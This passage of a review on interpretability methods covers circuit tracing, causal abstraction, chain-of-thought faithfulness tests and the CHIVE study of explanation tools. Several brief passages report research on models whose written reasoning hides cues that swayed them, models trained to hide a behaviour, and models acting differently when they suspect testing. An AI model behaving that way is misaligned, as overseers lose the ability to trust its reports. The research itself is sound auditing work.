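*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted circuit tracing to FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a text prompt. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains only one feature at one position and step. For features in the image stream, readable features supplied 46% of the input after pruning, error terms supplied 30% and the original inputs 12%, with the rest lost to pruning and thresholds. For features in the text stream, readable features supplied 84%.

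The researchers compared the graphs' predictions with the finished pictures, which annotators labelled without knowing the condition. Across 20 prompts, the text stream's share of the contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, which implies that changing text features should affect the picture only in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. This is a clear success for the graphs, although earlier research had already found the same shift without circuits.

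Another graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to inhibit cat features. Reversing this feature alone in prompts about dogs produced no cats in 36 pictures. Mazur and colleagues count this as a correct prediction because other features still represented the dog, but they could also easily have presented a few cats as support. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat in 36 pictures, while making both changes produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The combined test also suppressed the dog features less strongly, so it did not isolate the effect of reversing the feature that appears to inhibit cats.

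In their best-controlled experiment, they asked the model for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which it tends to draw in red. They suppressed a feature for red along with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. The table shows the percentage of pictures with each result, over eight prompts and 30 random starting points.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
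|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| With the three most often active alongside the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

Choosing features that are often active alongside the red one, with no information about connections, worked nearly as well as choosing them from the graph. The graph scored 82.1%, and the difference of 5.4 points was not statistically significant. Its main advantage was that its choices destroyed fewer objects. Without this comparison, 82.1% would have looked like strong support for the graph. Tests of circuits in language models would benefit from the same control, because an intervention on relevant features can succeed even if the arrows between them are wrong.

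### Using language models to read the graphs

Labelling and grouping the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the task to GPT-5 mini, for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. They traced Gemma-2-2B with the open-source library released in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 mini described each feature from examples of text that activate it, then sorted the descriptions into groups.

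On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups in Gemma made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, including on questions the model had answered wrongly.

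These results confirm that the intermediate concept is usually present and has an effect, but not that the annotator recovers paths, because it ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features. It also sees the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, so it can guess which concept to look for. All 100 questions should involve such a concept, so the experiment could not measure how often the annotator would report one that played no part. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture the known structure.

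In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use more of the information in the graph. They calculate which input tokens each neuron depends on and which output words it promotes, then group neurons with similar profiles. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's profile from the description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and calculated values. On eight groups from the Dallas task in Llama 3.1 8B, automatic descriptions averaged 0.774 for inputs, about the same as the human score of 0.779, and 0.812 for outputs, above the human score of 0.648. The system keeps the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions, which may explain some of its lead on outputs.

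This score compares a description with values calculated from gradients, so an accurate description of a misleading graph would also score well. Automatic reading makes it practical to examine many graphs, but it does not make the graphs more faithful. It also does not guarantee that they are useful for prediction, since circuit tracing gave no gain when Zhong and colleagues tested it on planted rules.

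Some researchers already use the graphs to judge other explanations. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's written reasoning with circuits traced from selected words in each sentence, and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. But a mismatch on any single answer could also arise because the circuit left out a step that the written reasoning correctly described, such as one that depends on attention.

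## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Tests of circuits and attribution graphs check whether a proposed explanation is good enough, but not whether a very different explanation of the same behaviour would also have passed. Nobody can check this for a large language model because it has far too many candidate explanations to list, but researchers can list them for a network with a handful of neurons.

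### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logic gates. Their main example computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- Circuit first: they ran every subset of neurons and connections as a standalone network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations.
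- Algorithm first: they wrote XOR as a combination of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They kept a match if changing those neurons always had the effect that the formula predicts.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second search tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

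As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings for one circuit in another XOR network. In one labelling, the output neuron computes "not P", and in another it computes "Q and not P", where P and Q are the signals it receives. The two differ only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen for any input to the network. If labellings that give every neuron the same value on every input are counted as one, there are six instead of 24.

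The remaining six differ in where they set the cut-off between 0 and 1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a low cut-off it represents "not both", and with a high cut-off it represents "neither". Both descriptions are true of the same signal, and a description with three levels would include both.

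The algorithm-first search on this network was also more selective than the totals suggest. Only four of the 56 formulas for XOR had a perfect match. All four use the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. But they don't identify a single location for the second fact, because two neurons carry it and a match can use either.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers are about as small as the logic-gate networks, so this is weak evidence about large models.

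### Testing more inputs

One way to choose among circuits that all compute XOR is to test them on more than the four standard inputs. Experimenters tried this on a network with two neurons in each hidden layer, adding noise to the inputs and using values far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. When the network had been trained with noise, these tests did not distinguish the two best circuits. When it had been trained without noise, one circuit withstood noise better and another did better far from the training data, so which circuit was best depended on the test inputs.

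More than one circuit can match a network's output on every possible input, because the network may run two identical sub-circuits when either would be enough.

### Exchanging signals that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test of the individual steps. The hypothesis must specify which parts of the model matter and what each represents. This determines which activations the experimenter can exchange between inputs without changing the model's behaviour.

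For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and returns "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other without changing the output, and C's activation can come from any input.

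The full test makes as many of these exchanges as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the output and has a role in the hypothesis, pick a random input on which that role has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from an unrelated random input.
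4. Work backwards through the model in the same way, picking new inputs at each step, and then compute the output.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with that of the intact model.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The model kept 93% of its performance under the exchanges that the hypothesis allows. This fell to 88% when the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, and to 84% when it instead included more detail about the third head. With both additions it fell to 72%, so the detailed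 account is partly wrong or incomplete.

A vague hypothesis has an advantage in this test because it allows fewer exchanges. A hypothesis that allows none would score 100% and explain nothing, so scores are comparable only between hypotheses of similar detail. The test also checks only which inputs a component treats alike. If a component compares two numbers, the hypotheses "they are equal" and "they are different" allow the same exchanges. Redwood Research accepts that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

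### Changing a step and predicting the result

Causal scrubbing makes exchanges that should leave the behaviour intact. Causal abstraction uses changes that should alter it in a predictable way. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding signal in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

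τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i)),

where τ translates the network's signals into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the signals into changes to the variables.

Their example is a task from animal psychology, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. With the objects coded as 0 or 1, a two-step algorithm first computes B₁, whether x₁ equals x₂, and B₂, whether x₃ equals x₄. It then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. A slightly simplified version of their network computes

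h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|,

and answers "yes" if y is 0. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁. To test it, the experimenter gives h₁ and h₂ their values from a source input while the network runs on a base input, the same kind of interchange intervention as in InterpBench.

| Run | Input | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer |
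|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | match, match | yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | mismatch, mismatch | yes | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |
| Base with the first pair's result from the source | 1, 1, 0, 0 | mismatch, match | no | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | no |

The answer changes to "no" although both original answers were "yes", so the swap did more than copy the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. With N possible inputs, and H for the signals that are supposed to represent B,

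IIA = (1/N²) × (number of base–source pairs for which the network with H swapped and the algorithm with B swapped give the same answer).

The 16 inputs give 256 pairs. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together gives an IIA of 1. Swapping h₁ alone gives 168/256, or 0.66, compared with 0.5 for swapping nothing, so the test correctly rejects the idea that h₁ by itself represents B₁.

But swapping the inputs x₁ and x₂ also gives an IIA of 1, although the network has not yet compared anything at that point. Their values determine B₁, so replacing them replaces everything computed from them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns a separate set of signals to each variable. This rules out x₁ and x₂ as the location of B₁,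 because they already represent the algorithm's inputs.

### When the mapping does the work

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, which did well on the MIB benchmark, normally limits this map to rotations.

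Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
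- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The four-input network shows how this can happen. A rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then outputs "yes" if the two results agree. It is correct for every combination of inputs, because both algorithms output "yes" exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1, but the network never makes those comparisons. Its hidden layer also violates the second assumption. h₁ and h₂ are both 0 whether x₁ and x₂ are both 0 or both 1, so no map can recover the rival's comparisons from this layer.

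If we add two hidden units that copy x₁ and x₃ but have no outgoing connections, the network still computes its answer the same way, but the hidden layer now contains enough information to reconstruct all four inputs. An unrestricted map can therefore reconstruct them and make the rival algorithm's comparisons. After the experimenter swaps the results of those comparisons, the map can convert the altered inputs back into activations. The rival algorithm gets an IIA of 1 because the map makes comparisons that the network does not.

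Sutter and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, using the indirect-object task and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the problem occurs even when the theorem's fifth assumption fails. On a small network with random weights, maps trained for the two-pair task reached an IIA above 80%.

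The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. On the two-pair task, an algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% with every type of map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small, since the network seemed to contain the information.

### Restricting the mapping

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while that of an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Some networks also seem to store information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

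Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. One of their examples shows why the class matters. A circuit computes B₁ and, in a separate single step, the final answer. It doesn't use B₁ to compute the answer, and it never stores B₂. But B₂ can be calculated from B₁ and the answer, because it is "match" exactly when they agree. With a permissive enough map, this circuit therefore implements the two-step algorithm. Changing B₁ in the algorithm then corresponds to rewiring the circuit, not just replacing one of its signals.

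Linear maps have a similar weakness. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron with no outgoing connections to a language model, which records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction in the activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined signal makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number. They prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

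Sutter and colleagues also found an example that a researcher might believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. Using a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment, the researchers found a signal in Llama 3.1 8B that behaved like this carry. Replacing it with the signal from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this largely worked. But when they removed the two dimensions containing the signal, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

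This is good evidence that the signal is not the model's normal route, though other components may have compensated for the loss. The activations gave further evidence, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. By contrast, Pythia-1b has a genuine feature for whether a subject is singular or plural, and the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their usual verbs.

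Restricting the map therefore leaves at most one path for a given set of permitted maps, and that path still needs checks on the original run. The copied inputs in the four-input network would fail such a check, because setting them to zero removes the information the rival algorithm depends on but leaves every answer unchanged.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Another reply is to choose the explanation with the fewest parts or the simplest map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that perfect alignment required less complex maps as training progressed, so complexity tells us something about what the network has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who trained probes on activations had the same problem earlier and never agreed on a solution.

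In the logic-gate networks, Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favour of a very different one just because it uses one more neuron. Preferring simpler explanations can even lead researchers away from the decision path, because it favours leaving out one of two identical sub-circuits when the network runs both. It is reasonable to test simpler explanations first, but the network may not have taken the simplest path.

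### Requiring predictions on new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues confirmed this on the indirect-object task, where IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. They consider generalisation important for distinguishing a real account of a network from a memorised one. Lee and colleagues' standard of prediction would also exclude such maps.

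However, the maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind as the training data, including in networks with random weights. The test is therefore strict only if the new inputs differ in a way that matters to the hypothesis. It also failed to expose the false link between gender and verb number. That link held on sentences left out of training, because a direction that separates male from female subjects will usually separate new ones too.

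XOR has only four standard inputs, so testing predictions on new ones requires adding noise or using unusual values. Méloux and colleagues found that noise during training had no significant effect on the number of matches in the algorithm-first search. In the other search, it reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of labellings. Testing predictions on new inputs can rule out many false paths, but several may remain.

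### Accepting several accounts

Explanations of a network can seem to disagree only because they describe it at different levels of detail. For the four-input network, "it compares the first pair, then works out the answer" is a coarser description than the two-step algorithm, and both are true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one valid alignment.

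Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and therefore kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed, but some of their explanations still conflicted. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation is only needed to predict or control the network, having several may do no harm.

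That is a reasonable position for someone who wants to steer a model. It is less satisfactory for the lender who must state the factors it actually considered, because two accounts can both predict every refusal but name different factors. Someone who accepts accounts at different levels can still hold that each level has a true path, but someone who accepts conflicting accounts at the same level has given up the goal of recovering it.

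Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend that goal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network trained to generalise contains structure that an explanation can get right or wrong. They call the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of this structure its ur-explanation, and they hold that it is unique. Behavioural faithfulness means that an explanation and a model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that their steps match as well. By their definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

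sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i,

where sᵢ is the intermediate activation that the explanation gives and xᵢ is the model's own. Researchers can record every xᵢ exactly, so there is something definite for an explanation to match.

This definition answers the claim that only outputs can be compared, and it separates the two loan models if the record shows which tests each one ran. It is less decisive for explanations stated in concepts. Someone must choose how to translate a concept such as "the first pair matches" into an activation, and how close that must be to the network's actual activation. A permissive translation would allow the rival algorithm for the four-input network again. The definition also ignores the connections between values, so it would give equal scores to the XOR labellings "not P" and "Q and not P", which agree on every activation that occurs. An experimenter could separate them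 by forcing both P and Q to 0 and observing the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case is most convincing when applied to what happened inside the network. Each run has exactly one full record of activations, and an account that contradicts it is wrong. More than one higher-level account may fit that record, depending on the translation. But some accounts fail under every translation, as the rival algorithm does when the hidden layer has no copies of x₁ and x₃.

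## Predicting how a model responds to edited prompts

To compare an explanation with a network's internal record, researchers must first decide how to translate concepts into activations. They can avoid that step by testing the explanation on behaviour alone. They change the input, ask an observer to predict the model's new output, and check whether the explanation made the prediction more accurate. Researchers call an explanation's ability to improve these predictions counterfactual simulatability. They can measure it on any model they can query, even if nobody knows the model's internal steps.

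### Planted hints

A simpler test came into wide use first. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, for example by attributing one of the answers to an expert. If the cue changes the model's answer but the model's written explanation doesn't mention the cue, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The experimenter has partial ground truth because they know the cue affected the answer.

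Young (2026) ran such a test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is defined, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

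Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard, checking whether the reasoning recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preferences. All 15 models they tested recorded such a decision less often when the cue arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. However, only 43% to 58% of the answers followed the cue. The researchers cued both sides of every question, so a model that ignored the cue would still match it about half the time. The cue may therefore not have influenced some of the answers with no recorded decision.

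Hint tests can be too lenient or too harsh. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole prompt as its explanation. The paper therefore measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some settings, a larger reasoning budget raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to as much as 90%. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, so their argument is compatible with the advice in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) not to rely on such reasoning without further verification.

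The test also needs models that are swayed by the hints, and the most capable models increasingly ignore them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. Mayne and colleagues note in a summary of their work that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues replace planted hints with ordinary changes to the input. Their test has four steps:

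1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and predicts how the first model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's real answer.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

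Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 80 with them. The explanations have removed 10 of its 30 errors, so the NSG is 0.33. If accuracy had fallen to 64%, the NSG would be −0.2, meaning the explanations misled the predictor.

The questions come from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. In one, the model reads a patient's age, sex and test results and judges whether the patient has heart disease. For most of the datasets, the similar question describes another real record that differs in one or two fields, which avoids the unnatural inputs that were a problem in the deletion tests. The researchers studied 18 models using 7,000 question pairs and averaged the results from five predictors. Other groups also compare predictions made with and without explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate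 Equally* (2026) keeps the context and changes the question, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. It also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, but this inconsistency doesn't explain all of it. Mayne and colleagues estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would give an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

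Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

An explanation may be useful because of the general knowledge it contains rather than any knowledge of the model it describes. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The last column of the table shows the second figure divided by the first.

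| Family of the model under study | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues stress that a model's own explanations did better in every family, and conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but the last column matters more for path recovery because it shows that about nine-tenths of the gain came from information a different model could supply when explaining its own decision. The rest may not describe the steps behind a particular answer either, since a model may have learned about its own general tendencies in training.

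### Finding causes by editing real prompts

Tables of patients have few fields, and people who use chatbots write much messier prompts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in realistic conversations and investigates its causes:

1. Sample: the model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
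2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out a surprising behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. Investigate: an agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this about 10 to 15 times to test different causes.
4. Verify: a language model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

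For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The effect of the edit is

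rate after the edit − rate before = 1/30 − 26/30 = −0.83,

a fall of 83 percentage points. Further edits narrowed down the cause. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was about 57%, and with `range` and `offset` about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. The names apparently led Gemma to treat the parameters as the limits of the range.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of edits as ground truth, because a language model wrote the explanation and it may be partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a given edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds makes chance less likely to mislabel a claim, since with 30 answers each before and after the edit,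 the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 13 points.

### No gain from reading activations

The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help a predictor judge these claims. The baseline predictor saw only the conversation and the claim. The others could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
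- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, each with a short description.

The next table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each figure is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 as predictor | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini-3.1-Pro as predictor |
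|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool made Gemini's predictions better than they were with the conversation alone, and two clearly made them worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for a larger set of claims without the researchers' quality filters. Longer tool outputs and more queries did not help. This is strong evidence that these tools do not help with this task, and it extends the poor result for sparse autoencoders from planted rules to behaviour that nobody planted.

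Karvonen and colleagues explain the result by noting that the tools' outputs almost never stated that the edited feature of the prompt caused the behaviour. The outputs usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. Among 479 true claims, the descriptions that the predictor requested from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only three cases (0.6%). Requesting a description for every token would have raised this to 1.2%.

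Without that link, a description can suggest the wrong cause. In one conversation, the user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch but named no channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Such errors offset the cases in which an interpretability tool helped.

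The same tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to hide an unusual behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves traces in the activations that have nothing to do with the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself, which does not stand out.

In a blog post on the same work, Karvonen and colleagues add two cautions. Most behaviours in the test were simple, such as a coding mistake, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour that has a clearer internal representation. Anthropic also uses the tools mainly for claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it considered a way around its permissions legitimate, which experimenters often cannot test by editing a prompt. But they note that these claims usually imply a prediction. A belief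 that the action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have acted without it. They therefore regard causal claims from these tools as suggestive until further experiments support them.

In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the test fair but says it favours methods based on inputs and outputs, because every cause in it is something an experimenter can edit in the prompt. The tools may be more valuable where such edits are impractical, for example when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. That is a reasonable limit on the conclusion, but nobody has shown that the tools identify causes correctly in those cases, which are also the hardest to check.

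### Self-explanations on harder cases

CHIVE also found models' own explanations less useful than Mayne and colleagues had. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five predictors judge the claims. The researchers then trained both models to explain their behaviour using findings from CHIVE. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

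Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. When a model classifies a patient from a handful of fields, an explanation that names the important ones is easy to write and to use. It is harder to identify the phrase that caused an odd mistake in a long conversation. A positive NSG on tables is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, according to Karvonen and colleagues, the method in Peter Hase and Christopher Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 points on hint tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

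Training models to predict the effects of edits worked better than training them to explain their behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B improved greatly and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on new claims. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as accurately as Qwen3-8B did.

### Prediction without the path

The Llama result shows that accurate prediction may reveal little about a model's steps. Llama learned only from examples of Qwen's behaviour, with no access to Qwen's activations or weights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on Gemma without that training, presumably by drawing on general knowledge of how language models tend to behave. NSG partly corrects for this by subtracting how well the predictor does without the explanation, much as Zhong and colleagues controlled for what an auditor could learn by asking. But an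 explanation can still raise the score by drawing attention to general facts, as the explanations from other model families did.

An accurate explanation of a decision path can also score worse than an inaccurate one. For example, loan model B checks debt first and checks income only if the debt is low enough. It refuses an applicant who earns 25,000 and owes 15,000. The table shows three edits to the application and the predictions of an observer who assumes that the stated reasons were the only obstacles. Without an explanation, the observer predicts no change.

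| Explanation | Income raised to 35,000 | Debt cut to 5,000 | Both | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | refuse | refuse | refuse | – |
| "The debt was too high" | refuse | approve | approve | 0 |
| "The income was too low" | approve | refuse | approve | 0 |
| "The income and the debt both failed" | refuse | refuse | approve | 1 |
| Model B's real answer | refuse | refuse | approve | |

Only the first explanation describes the path, because model B never checked this applicant's income. That explanation scores no better than the false one about income. The explanation with a perfect score is the most useful of the three to an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it misdescribes what the model did because it includes a test that the model never ran. A full description of either loan model's procedure would also score 1.

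CHIVE's explanations can omit steps in the same way. The explanation of `randomNum` predicts which names cause the error, but it does not show whether the names changed how Gemma represented the code or took effect only when Gemma summarised the range. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) object to behavioural tests and propose checking a model's explanation against its activations. Suppose a model answers "Sweden" when asked where the director of the film *Persona* comes from, and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed it. They would decode the activations at selected points to see whether Bergman appears. This checks for an intermediate step that tests with edited prompts could miss. However, the result depends on how reliably a tool can decode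 activations, and finding Bergman would not show that the model used this information to reach its answer.

### What an edit can still rule out

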